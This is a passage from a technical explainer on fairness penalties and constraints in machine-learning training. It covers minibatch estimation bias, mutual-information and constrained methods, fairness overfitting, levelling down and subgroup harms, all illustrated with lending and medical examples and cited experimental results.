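The result is zero if the two groups' distributions are the same, because people are then as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only in that case.

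The squared L2 distance is a special case, with a kernel based on the distance between two scores:

squared L2 = average |S − S′| between the groups − ½ × average |S − S′| within group 0 − ½ × average |S − S′| within group 1

This version needs no bandwidth. Its slope for each person is proportional to the rate gap at that person's score, so it can influence scores anywhere on the scale.

An ordinary batch estimate is too high because it pairs each person with themselves. These pairs always have zero distance, so they make each group look more uniform than it is. The correction leaves them out and divides the sum over the remaining pairs by n(n − 1) instead of n². In the fair batch of 128, the ordinary estimate of the squared L2 distance averages 0.014 and the corrected one averages zero. The corrected estimate can be negative for a single batch, which allows errors to cancel across batches.

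The proof has four steps:

1. Two different people in a batch are independent draws from their groups. The average of K over such pairs therefore equals its true average, and so does any sum of these averages.
2. A pair within a group requires at least two people. The method keeps adding people to a batch until it has reached its target size and contains at least two members of each group.
3. This rule distorts the prediction loss, because the last person in an extended batch always comes from the scarcer group. The method reweights the loss in such batches so that the scarcer group counts as one person out of N − 1, as if the forced last draw had not happened.
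4. If the kernel and the loss are piecewise differentiable and their gradients are not too extreme, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average. The gradient of the corrected estimate is then unbiased.

With suitable learning rates, training converges on average to a point where the gradient of the true objective is zero. That point may not be the best solution. Larger batches still help by reducing random variation.

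Rychener and colleagues tested the correction by training small neural networks with and without it, leaving the penalty otherwise unchanged. One task used synthetic data whose distribution changed after every 2,000 people. Without the correction, training with batches of 4 stopped improving after about 500 people, at a relatively high loss, while training with batches of 50 kept improving, but slowly. The corrected method learned quickly and reached a low loss with batches of 4.

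Another task was to predict heroin use from a survey of 1,885 people, with race as the group. A network without a penalty had a maximum gap of about 0.20. The uncorrected penalty reduced the gap, but the results depended strongly on the batch size. The corrected penalty gave high accuracy and low unfairness at every batch size tested. The experiments are small, but they isolate the effect of the bias well because little else changed.

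The comparison also fits the algebra. In a batch with n₀ and n₁ people, the ordinary squared L2 estimate is on average too high by

½ × (average distance within group 0)/n₀ + ½ × (average distance within group 1)/n₁

Without the correction, training therefore also penalizes differences between people in the same group. This extra penalty has the most weight when batches and groups are small.

### Equalized odds and several protected attributes

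Equalized odds compares people with the same true label, which divides each batch further. If a quarter of the people in the example have a positive label, a batch of 128 contains about three minority members and 29 majority members with that label. With evenly spread scores, a fair model would have an expected ABCC of 0.19 for these people, twice the earlier figure. About one batch in six would contain fewer than two minority members with a positive label, too few to form a pair.

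Rychener and colleagues handle equalized odds by adding a separate penalty for each label. They also ran experiments on equal opportunity, which considers only people with a positive label. To get enough people from both groups in those experiments, they increased the batch size from 128 to 512 on their two smaller classification datasets. In the example above, a batch of 512 would almost always contain at least two people of each kind.

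Using several protected attributes causes the same shortage. Three yes-or-no attributes define eight groups and 28 pairs of groups to compare. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) formed eight groups from sex, race and relationship status in the Adult data, and the smallest contained about 2% of people. A batch of 128 would include two or three people from that group, and often none with a positive label. A developer could instead add one penalty per attribute, as Rychener and colleagues suggest. Each penalty would then compare larger groups, but equal treatment by sex and by race separately does not guarantee equal treatment for, say, women of a particular race.

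### Estimating mutual information from a batch

*MIFair* replaces the many comparisons with one number. Mutual information measures how much a decision D reveals about a person's group A:

I(A; D) = Σ P(a, d) × log [ P(a, d) / (P(a) × P(d)) ]

The sum runs over all groups a and decisions d. It is zero only if decisions and groups are independent, and it works for any number of groups and classes. For equal opportunity, the same sum includes only people with a positive label.

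Counting actual decisions would give no gradient, so Monnier and colleagues use probabilities. A person with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an approval and 0.3 of a refusal:

estimated P(a, approved) = (1/N) × sum of the scores of people in group a

The estimated P(a) is the group's share of the batch, and the estimated P(approved) is the average score. This estimate requires no densities, so it avoids the problem that made mutual information so inaccurate in the simulation by Han and colleagues.

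The estimate also measures less, because for yes-or-no decisions and demographic parity it depends only on each group's size and average score. When the averages are equal, as in the eleven-person example, the estimate is zero even if a threshold would treat the groups very differently. With two groups, penalising it is another way of penalising the gap between their average scores.

The logarithm also biases the batch estimate. In the batch of 13 and 115, a fair model with evenly spread scores would have an expected estimate of about 0.0013, using natural logarithms, although its true mutual information is zero. A true difference of 0.1 between the groups' averages, 0.4 and 0.5, would give only 0.0018. With eight groups, the fair model's expected estimate rises to roughly 0.009. Monnier and colleagues measured 0.0037 for their untreated model on Adult, so with eight groups in batches of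 128, the noise would be larger than the unfairness the penalty is meant to remove.

Monnier and colleagues warn that a batch must be large and include every group, and on Adult they used the entire training set of 33,916 people as a single batch. This reduces the expected error to about 0.00003, but their Adult results therefore do not show how the penalty performs on small batches. Even with all the data, equal opportunity was harder to achieve than demographic parity. Bringing every difference between groups below 0.2 took a penalty weight about 80 times as large. They attribute the weaker results to the shortage of positive labels, which made the estimates least reliable for non-white groups.

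### Larger batches, balanced batches and running averages

Larger batches are the simplest remedy, and they work for any metric. In the experiment on synthetic data, results without the correction improved when the batch grew from 4 to 50 people. Rychener and colleagues used batches of 2,048 on Adult and COMPAS, although their correction does not depend on batch size. The drawback of larger batches is that each pass through the data has fewer training steps. Comparing all pairs also takes memory that grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch 16 times as large needs 256 times as much.

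One way to balance a batch is to fix each group's share at its share of the training data, so that every batch of 128 contains exactly 13 minority members. Rychener and colleagues did this in their experiments on fixed datasets, where it keeps the gradient unbiased and makes the extended batches of random size unnecessary. Another way is to draw 64 people from each group. Unlike the first, this gives the minority more weight in the estimate, and it cuts the fair model's expected ABCC from 0.092 to 0.055. The prediction loss then needs reweighting, with 10% of the weight on the minority and 90% on the majority, or the model will be trained as if the minority were half the population. Each minority member is also reused about five times as often. The evidence for equal groups is this calculation, whereas the evidence for fixed shares includes a proof and experiments.

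A running average combines gaps from many batches, so that a small batch no longer has to supply the whole estimate. A method from *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) gives a theoretical basis for something similar. The method rewrites a nonlinear penalty with the help of an extra variable. For a squared gap d², the idea is

d² = the largest value of 2wd − w² for any number w

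The maximum is at w = d. For a fixed w, the expression is linear in d, so a batch gives an unbiased gradient. Training lowers the objective by adjusting the model and raises it by adjusting w. If D is the gap in the current batch and α is the step size, each step changes w as follows:

new w = old w + 2α × (D − old w)

This is a running average of the batch gaps. The actual method applies the same idea to a relative of mutual information:

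Σ P(a, d)² / (P(a) × P(d)) − 1

The paper proves that training converges to an approximate solution for any batch size, even a single person, and for any number of protected attributes. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) notes that this measure is never smaller than ordinary mutual information, so when it is small, mutual information is small too. The proof covers the joint adjustment of the model and the extra variable, but not every running average that a developer might add to a penalty. An average that changes too slowly will reflect an earlier version of the model.

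The convergence result for small batches applies to the penalty's value on the training data. That value is itself an estimate, and *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* describes it as only asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its bias disappears as the training set grows. The penalty can therefore still be inaccurate if the training set contains too few members of a group, even after the error from small batches is corrected.

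## Why can a model that satisfies the penalty in training be unfair on new data?

A model trained with accurate gradients can still be unfair. Training may end with a large gap on the training data. Even if the gap is small there, it may be larger for other people from the same population. The population may also change after training.

### What a fixed penalty weight guarantees

With a fixed penalty weight λ, training leaves any gap whose removal would raise the prediction loss by more than λ per unit. The size of the remaining gap depends on the data and the model, so no value of λ guarantees a particular limit, such as a gap of at most 0.1.

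Some levels of fairness may even be out of reach for every λ. Suppose a bank can choose among only three models.

| Model | Prediction loss | Gap | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 + 0.20λ |
| B | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.46 + 0.10λ |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Model A has the lowest objective when λ is below 0.5, and model C when λ is above 0.5. Model B never has the lowest objective, although it predicts better than C and has half the gap of A. This can happen with neural networks because their training problem is not convex. For the same reason, gradient descent may stop at a poor solution for the chosen λ.

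The two parts of the objective can also pull the parameters in opposite directions. If g is the gradient of the prediction loss and f is the gradient of the penalty, a small step with learning rate η changes the penalty by about

−η × (g · f + λ|f|²)

When the prediction-loss gradient g and the penalty gradient f have a negative dot product, a small step that follows only the prediction loss raises the penalty. For example, if g = (3, 0) and f = (−1, 1), a small step on the combined loss lowers the penalty only if the penalty weight λ is above 1.5, and lowers the prediction loss only if λ is below 3. These limits change from step to step, but λ stays fixed. When training converges, g = −λf, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

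Khatti and colleagues found the effect of the penalty weight hard to predict. On their law-student data, a stronger penalty sometimes produced a less fair model, so reaching a chosen level of fairness would take repeated training with different weights.

### Constraints and multipliers

A constraint states the required level directly:

minimise prediction loss(θ) subject to gap(θ) ≤ ε

A common way to enforce it is with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training:

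new λ = λ + α × (gap − ε), or 0 if that is negative

Here α is a step size. The multiplier rises as long as the gap is above ε and falls when the gap is below it. One of the algorithms from Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, repeats three steps:

1. Change the model's parameters to lower the prediction loss plus λ times a smooth surrogate for the violation.
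2. Measure the true violation by counting decisions. This step needs no surrogate because it only affects λ.
3. Raise or lower λ according to the true violation.

In the three-model example with ε = 0.1, λ would stay near 0.5 and training would keep switching between A and C. Cotter and colleagues therefore save 100 versions of the model during training and look for the best random mixture. Randomly assigning half of the applicants to A and half to C gives an average loss of 0.45 and a gap of at most 0.10, which is better than model B. With m constraints, a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough. However, two applicants with identical features may get different decisions by chance.

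Khatti and colleagues keep a single model and build their limits on the ratio of approval rates into every training step, using a method called sequential quadratic programming. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Approximate the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic function and each constraint by a linear one.
2. Find the best step while ignoring the constraints. If it satisfies the linear constraints, use it.
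3. Otherwise, hold one constraint exactly at its limit and solve again. Do this for each limit and use the best step that satisfies all the constraints. If there is none, hold two constraints at their limits.
4. Choose the length of the step using a merit value that combines the loss with the total violation. Later in training, reduce the learning rate when this value stops improving.

In the experiments, tightening the constraint made the models steadily fairer and reduced accuracy less than a penalty did. The comparison is not exact, because the penalty applied to the squared difference between approval rates and the constraint applied to their ratio.

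Strict constraints, like a very large penalty weight, can leave a model almost useless. On the Adult training data, requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 gave an accuracy of 81.4%. Adding a second fairness constraint lowered accuracy to 75.7%, only 0.1 points above the 75.6% that would come from predicting a low income for everybody.

### Choosing group weights with BADR

A penalty can close a gap by making predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, call a model Pareto efficient if no other model has a lower loss for one group without a higher loss for another. On three samples of census employment data, they showed that penalised models were often well short of this standard. Their method, BADR, searches only among efficient models. It gives each group a weight and solves two nested problems:

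- outer problem: choose weights u₀ and u₁, which add up to 1, to make the model θ(u) as fair as possible
- inner problem: find the model θ(u) that minimises u₀ × (loss in group 0) + u₁ × (loss in group 1)

Retraining the model for every choice of weights would be slow, so the large-scale version of BADR updates the weights and the model together:

1. Take one gradient step on the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss.
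2. Update a helper vector v, which approximates −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the unfairness metric. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss.
3. Multiply v by the gradient of each group's loss. The result estimates how unfairness would change if that group's weight rose and the model were retrained.
4. Move the weights in the direction that lowers unfairness, then adjust them so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

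The convergence proof requires strongly convex losses, such as those of regularised logistic regression, so it does not cover neural networks. It also guarantees only that small changes in the weights would not improve the result further. Tanji and colleagues found that fairness often had several local minima as the weights varied.

In tests with logistic regression on 102 samples of census data, BADR had an average unfairness of 0.295 on test data, compared with 0.343 when both groups had equal weight. The unfairness metric compares people from different groups who have similar labels. Accuracy was almost the same (76.3% and 76.4%). In a broader set of experiments, every method was less fair on test data than on training data, but the difference was smallest for BADR. The competing methods were other ways of weighting groups, so the results do not show that BADR gives fairer models than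 a penalty.

BADR can help only when shared parameters force a trade-off between fitting one group and fitting another. A network flexible enough to fit each group separately would give nearly the same scores whatever weights the groups were given, as long as none was zero. If the groups' repayment rates differ, those scores will still tend to produce different approval rates.

### When a network fits its training labels

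A model that predicts every label correctly satisfies equalized odds exactly. An equalized-odds penalty therefore has nothing to correct in a network that fits its training labels perfectly, even if the network is unfair to new applicants.

A demographic-parity penalty still affects such a network. In the Adult training data that Khatti and colleagues used, 30.9% of men and 11.2% of women earn more than $50,000, so a network that predicted every label correctly would predict high earnings for men about 20 percentage points more often than for women.

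An experiment by Cotter and colleagues on COMPAS shows this problem for equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds. They required each group's rate of positive predictions among people with a positive label to be at most 5 percentage points above the overall rate. A small neural network trained without this constraint exceeded the limit by 0.4 points on the training data and 4.6 points on the test data, while its error rate rose from 21.6% in training to 35.3% in testing. Enforcing the constraint on the training data still left a violation of 2.9 points on the test data.

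Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, studied a much larger network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the gap between men and women in AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it. The table shows the average gap over the five conditions.

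| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of average scores | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the network overfits the penalties, and that a penalty can make it less fair than training without one. The evidence of harm is weak because the test set contains only 234 images. If a quarter of the patients of each sex have a condition and the true AUC is 0.8 for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.06 between their measured AUCs. On the validation set, which has about 44,700 images, the equalized-odds penalty left the average gap unchanged. The results are therefore stronger evidence that this penalty did not help than that it made the network less fair.

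### Measuring and bounding fairness overfitting

A model can overfit a demographic-parity penalty too. A flexible model can lower the measured gap by adjusting the scores of the people in the training sample, without reducing the gap on new data.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define the fairness generalisation error as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They trained networks on COMPAS with no penalty and with three fairness penalties. All the networks had a noticeable error, especially with little training data. Some penalties reduced the error slightly, while others increased it, sometimes to twice that of the unpenalised network. A model with twice the error can still have a smaller gap on new data if the penalty reduces the training gap by more than it increases the error.

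They also derived an upper limit on the error. For large groups, it is approximately

error ≤ √[ (n/2) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)² × I ]

Here n is the number of people in the training data, n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and I is the mutual information between the trained model and those people's features and groups. A model that memorises individuals has a large I. With equal groups, the limit is √(8I/n). If one group makes up 10% of the data, the limit is about 2.8 times as large for the same I. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label.

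This form of the bound is too loose to be useful for most networks. With 2,500 people in equal groups, it guarantees an error below 0.05 only if the model contains less than about 0.8 nats (just over one bit) of information about them. Laakom and colleagues therefore derived tighter versions that use differences between losses instead of the model's parameters. One of these closely followed the measured errors on COMPAS.

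Because group sizes play a role, the researchers tried batches with equal numbers from each group. The table shows the gap between men and women on COMPAS test data.

| Penalty | Training people | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 250 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Mean gap | 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Hilbert-Schmidt criterion | 2,500 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 2,500 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

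Balancing the groups helped in every case, though by very different amounts. Less overfitting is one possible reason, but equal groups also make the batch penalty less noisy and give the smaller group more weight in the prediction loss.

Khatti and colleagues trained a modest network on 26,048 people from the Adult dataset and obtained similar fairness on training and test data, so overfitting is not inevitable.

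### Setting the multiplier on separate data

Cotter and colleagues reduce overfitting by fitting the model's parameters on the training data and choosing the multipliers on a separate validation set. Their three-step algorithm changes only in the second step, which now counts decisions in the validation set.

A network may have millions of parameters, but one constraint needs only one multiplier, so there is much less opportunity to fit the validation set by chance. For a version of the algorithm that tries a limited set of multipliers, they prove that, with probability 1 − p, the true violation differs from the validation violation by less than

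B × √[ (m × ln(10B/ε) + ln(2m/p)) / (2N) ]

N is the size of the validation set, m is the number of constraints, ε is now the precision of the optimisation, and B is a bound on how much one person can contribute. The limit does not depend on the number of model parameters. With two constraints, N = 10,000, B = 1, ε = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the difference is below 0.03. However, a person's contribution to a group's approval rate is divided by the group's share of the population, so for a 10% minority B is about 10 and the limit rises to 0.34.

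They also tested a simpler version, without this guarantee, on four datasets. The comparison method used all the same data to fit both the parameters and the multipliers. The table shows by how many percentage points each model exceeded its strictest limit on test data, with its error rate in brackets. A negative number means the model stayed below every limit.

| Dataset | No constraints | One dataset | Two datasets |
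|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 30.0 (14.2%) | 0.1 (18.1%) | −1.2 (19.5%) |
| Business matching | 27.8 (15.6%) | 4.2 (23.2%) | 4.1 (26.7%) |
| Adult | 7.5 (15.6%) | 1.3 (15.6%) | 0.8 (16.5%) |
| COMPAS | 4.6 (35.3%) | 2.9 (34.9%) | 0.6 (37.8%) |

All the constrained models came within 0.3 points of meeting their limits on the data used to enforce them. Fitting the parameters on one part of the data and enforcing the limits on another brought the test results closer to the limits on Adult and COMPAS, but made almost no difference on the business data. It also raised the error rate on every dataset, partly because only half of the data was left for fitting.

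When Cherepanova and colleagues computed the fairness penalty on held-out images, fairness on the test set was worse than with no penalty. Cotter and colleagues probably had more success because they used held-out data only to set a few multipliers, whereas Cherepanova and colleagues' training could adjust all the network's parameters to fit the held-out images.

### Variation between training runs

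Two runs of the same training program can produce models with different gaps between groups, because the program usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the data before each epoch (one pass through the training set). Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separated these two effects in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* by training a small network on census income data 50 times under each of three conditions. They measured average odds, the mean of the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates.

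Changing only the data order made fairness vary about as widely as changing both the order and the starting parameters. Changing only the starting parameters had much less effect. When runs shared the same data order, their fairness rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. Overall predictive performance varied much less than fairness in all these runs.

The most recent training steps had the strongest influence on fairness, regardless of the earlier steps, and predictions for under-represented groups were the easiest to change. Fairness could therefore shift sharply from one epoch to the next. It still varied under three mitigation methods, including a penalty on equalized odds. Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring fairness over many epochs of one run as a substitute for repeating the training, since this takes less compute.

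This variation can mislead a developer who picks the model that looks fairest on a validation set. Suppose that 50 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and that each validation measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 2.7 points on average, although the model that has it is no fairer than the others.

If the true gaps also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the model with the smallest validation gap will appear about 3.2 points fairer than average, and about half of that difference will be real. Choosing among runs can therefore help, but the validation result overstates the benefit. The developer needs a third dataset, not used in training or selection, to measure the chosen model's gap.

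### When the population changes

Even a model that is fair to the whole original population can become unfair without any change to its parameters. Suppose a bank's model gives salaried applicants a score of 0.7 and self-employed applicants a score of 0.4, regardless of group. In the training data, half of each group is self-employed. Both groups therefore have the same score distribution, and every measure of the demographic parity gap is zero.

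Later, the share of self-employed applicants in group 1 rises to 80%. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank now approves 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The rate gap is 0.3, ABCC is 0.09 and ABPC is 0.6. A penalty that compares only the overall distributions cannot prevent this, because those distributions matched during training.

Even the same change in both groups can make their approval rates differ. If the model gave self-employed people in group 1 a score of 0.7 and salaried people in that group 0.4, the two groups' overall score distributions would still match in training. But if the self-employed share then rose to 80% in both groups, the bank would approve 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1.

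Cherepanova and colleagues measured a related failure in face recognition. They changed the training loss to make the network separate women's faces from one another more clearly. For new photographs of people in the training data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. For 1,000 people who were not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. All the photographs came from CelebA, so the change was milder than the one a bank would face if it began lending in a new country.

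## If the penalised metric falls, does bias fall?

A penalty can lower its own metric on test data while other differences between groups hardly change. Han and colleagues showed this by re-evaluating existing methods with their new metrics. They trained networks on Adult and ACS-Income with a penalty on the mean gap between men and women, then measured other gaps in the same models. All values in the table are in percentage points, so ABPC, the area between the two groups' density curves, has a maximum of 200.

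| Dataset | Metric | No penalty | Mean-gap penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | mean gap | 25.93 | 1.30 | 95% |
| Adult | rate gap | 21.84 | 15.58 | 29% |
| Adult | ABPC | 98.62 | 80.62 | 18% |
| ACS-Income | mean gap | 7.97 | 1.60 | 80% |
| ACS-Income | ABPC | 14.74 | 3.69 | 75% |

On Adult, the penalty removed nearly all of the mean gap but less than a third of the rate gap and less than a fifth of ABPC. On ACS-Income, ABPC fell almost as much as the mean gap. (Its starting value of 14.74 must be slightly too low, because ABPC is always at least twice the mean gap.)

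To see how the Adult result can arise, suppose that 20% of men and 5% of women score 0.80, and everyone else scores 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate gap is 15 points. A model can make the average scores equal by raising the low-scoring women from 0.10 to 0.21. No woman gets a different decision, so the rate gap is still 15 points. ABPC rises from 0.3 to 1.9 because low-scoring men and women now have different scores. On ACS-Income, the two groups' distributions were much closer to begin with, which may be why a small shift in scores could narrow both gaps.

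### Nearly constant predictions

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same approval rate, but that rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, as *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out. A strong penalty can therefore produce a model that approves hardly anyone.

Han and colleagues' adversarially trained model had a rate gap of only 0.3 points on Adult, probably because it predicted a high income for very few people. About a quarter of the people in the data have a high income, but a model could match its accuracy of 76.34% by predicting a high income for just 2% of people, with five in six of those predictions correct.

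The rate gap cannot be large when a model makes so few positive predictions. A bank that approves 0.4% of men and 0.1% of women has a rate gap of only 0.3 percentage points, yet men are four times as likely to get a loan. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's, 0.25, shows this difference, and the low overall approval rate shows that the model is of little use.

### Scores moved just across the threshold

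Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at a threshold of 0.5, and its scores are accurate probabilities of repayment. Approving a woman whose score s is below the threshold adds 1 − 2s expected errors, and refusing a man whose score s is above it adds 2s − 1. Changing a decision therefore adds 0.02 expected errors at a score of 0.49 or 0.51, but 0.40 at 0.30 or 0.70.

If each group has one person at every hundredth of a point near the threshold, the bank can equalise the approval rates in several ways:

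| Change | Extra errors | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 20 more women | 4.2 | 60% |
| Refuse 20 more men | 4.2 | 40% |
| Approve 10 more women and refuse 10 more men | 2.2 | 50% |

Changing decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least because it affects only people close to the threshold. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that this kind of strategy is optimal for well-calibrated scores. Methods that act during training seem to produce similar solutions. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Lohaus and colleagues in which various methods for demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals.

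The ten additional women do get loans, but this may depend on a very small change in their scores. If the model raises their scores from about 0.45 to 0.51 and the bank later moves its threshold to 0.55, all ten would be refused again. A penalty on the gap at one threshold doesn't prevent this.

### What the model predicts under a penalty

A penalty also changes what a score means, because the loss function determines which quantity a model learns to predict. Property elicitation is the study of this relationship. For example, a model that minimises squared error predicts the probability of repayment, while one that minimises the number of wrong decisions predicts the more likely outcome.

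*Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) extends this theory to losses with a fairness penalty. Its main theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, adding a penalty leaves the best prediction unchanged for every possible population only if the penalty is constant or the quantity that minimises the loss also minimises the penalty alone. Demographic parity fails this test because its penalty is zero whenever everyone gets the same decision, whatever their chances of repaying.

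Finocchiaro's simplest example has two people from different groups, with probabilities of repayment p₁ and p₂. With the penalty weight λ defined as in the rest of this discussion, the model minimises

average chance of a wrong decision + λ × |decision 1 − decision 2|

Treating the two people differently adds λ to the objective. Comparing the four possible pairs of decisions shows that the model approves only one person if that person's probability is above 0.5 + λ and the other's is below 0.5 − λ. Otherwise, it approves both if p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and refuses both if it is below 1. The table shows the result for λ = 0.15, where the limits are 0.65 and 0.35.

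| p₁ | p₂ | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | approve person 2 | approve person 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | approve person 2 | approve both |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | approve person 2 | refuse both |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | approve both | approve both |

The same penalty has no effect in two of the four cases, helps person 1 in one, and harms person 2 without helping anyone in the other. If λ is above 0.5, the two people always get the same decision.

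Scores change in a similar way. Suppose a flexible model can tell two equally large groups apart and minimises cross-entropy plus λ times the mean gap. As long as group 0 has the higher average score, a member of group 0 with a true probability of p gets the score S that solves

S = p − 2λ × S × (1 − S)

For group 1, the minus sign becomes a plus. With λ = 0.1, people with a 50% chance of repaying score 0.45 in group 0 and 0.55 in group 1. The score is no longer a probability of repayment, which matters if the bank also uses it to estimate losses or set interest rates.

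Some fairness penalties don't change the best prediction, so a perfectly flexible model would make the same decisions with or without them. Examples are a penalty on the distance between each prediction and the person's true probability, and bounded group loss, which adds each group's average prediction loss and so gives people in small groups more weight. These penalties can help only when the model cannot fit everyone well and would otherwise fit a group poorly.

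Finocchiaro also trained linear models on two real datasets. In German Credit, 72.8% of applicants aged 25 or over and 57.8% of younger ones have good credit. Both figures are above one half, so under the theory the average member of each group would get the same decision even without a penalty. Finocchiaro found no significant effect on fairness at any penalty weight. In data on heart disease, the corresponding rates for the two sexes were 75% and 44.9%, on opposite sides of one half. A heavy demographic-parity penalty improved fairness somewhat there and lowered accuracy. But group averages are only a rough guide to a penalty's effect, since accuracy tended to fall only when λ was above about 0.43, while the two-person rule would change the decision at about 0.05.

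### Worse outcomes for the better-off group

Refusing both people in the example above is a case of levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off group, or every group, worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to it most when one group's loss brings no gain to another. They imagine a screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose it finds 90 of every 100 cancers in white patients and 70 in Black patients, and the hospital can raise the second figure to 80 before false alarms become too frequent. The hospital could then close the remaining gap by missing ten more of every 100 cancers in white patients. This last step would make the metric equal for both groups but would not help any Black patients.

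Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods reduced the gap in recall between groups by lowering average recall for every group. Recall is the share of actual positives that a model finds. None of the published approaches the study analysed had used held-out data to measure error rates. Large image networks make almost no errors on their training data, so these methods had little information about the real gaps. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that the gaps probably shrank because the models became worse in general.

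Results on tabular data about people are less discouraging. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight mitigation methods on 44 tasks, 32 of which involved a single protected attribute. They repeated each experiment 20 times and recorded results separately for the historically advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The table shows each group's average share of favourable predictions across those 32 tasks for four of the methods.

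| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 |
| Reweighting the training data | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 |
| Adjusting finished decisions for equalized odds | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |
| FairSMOTE, which rebalances the training data | 46.2% | 39.7% | 6.5 |

With adversarial training, about four fifths of the reduction came from fewer favourable predictions for the better-off group. The worse-off group still benefited, because its true-positive rate rose from 60.5% to 64.9%. The better-off group's rate fell from 70.4% to 65.4%.

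Across all eight methods, the share of favourable predictions fell significantly for the better-off group in 52% of cases and rose in 7%. For the worse-off group, it rose in 64% of cases and fell in 3%. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum. They also found that larger improvements in fairness came with larger losses for one group and larger gains for the other.

But when Chen and colleagues applied their strongest method only to the worse-off group, that group benefited and the better-off group kept its favourable predictions. Overall accuracy was similar to the ordinary version's, and the total share of favourable predictions was only 0.01 higher on average. A bank that can make a few more loans could use this approach, but a university with a fixed number of places could not, because each extra place for one group means one fewer for another.

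A single fairness value doesn't show whether a gap closed through gains for the disadvantaged group or losses for the advantaged one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn on Adult and AI Fairness 360 on German Credit, and found a mix of the two in both cases. They recommend requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers, instead of equal rates. A model then cannot meet the requirement by getting worse for the better-off group. Raising the lowest rate may still be difficult. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that mitigation methods are not always effective when a task is much harder for one group, and describes levelling down as an unsolved problem.

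### Harm shifted to subgroups

A penalty on the gap between men and women can close that gap by helping only some women. The table shows an example with four subgroups of equal size.

| Subgroup | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| Non-white men | 50% | 50% |
| White women | 50% | 80% |
| Non-white women | 30% | 30% |

The gap in approval rates between men and women falls from 15 points to zero. The gap between white and non-white applicants rises from 15 points to 30, and the largest gap between any two subgroups rises from 30 to 50. Non-white women, who had the lowest approval rate, are approved no more often than before.

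Adding a penalty for race does not fully solve the problem. With four subgroups of equal size, the bank could approve 70% of white men and non-white women but 30% of non-white men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each racial group would get loans, so both gaps would be zero, but approval rates would still differ by 40 points between some subgroups.

Chen and colleagues cite their own earlier study, which found that reducing bias for one attribute can increase it for others. They also cite work by Maheshwari and colleagues on image and language tasks with several protected attributes, where mitigation methods harmed the best-off subgroup without helping the worst-off one. The problem therefore occurs in practice, but how often will depend on how strongly the attributes overlap and which people are easiest for the model to reclassify.

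### Biased labels

A model that treats all subgroups alike according to its data may still be unfair if the labels are wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of systems that use past health costs as a measure of illness when choosing patients for extra care. People with less access to care have lower costs, so these systems underestimate how ill they are.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and 50 people in each group are seriously ill. In group 0, 40 of the ill patients have high costs. In group 1, which has less access to care, only 25 do. No healthy patient has high costs. A model that perfectly predicts high costs satisfies equalized odds on the cost labels. Yet it selects 80% of the ill patients in group 0 for extra care and only 50% in group 1. Nobody could detect this disparity from the predictions, groups and cost labels alone.

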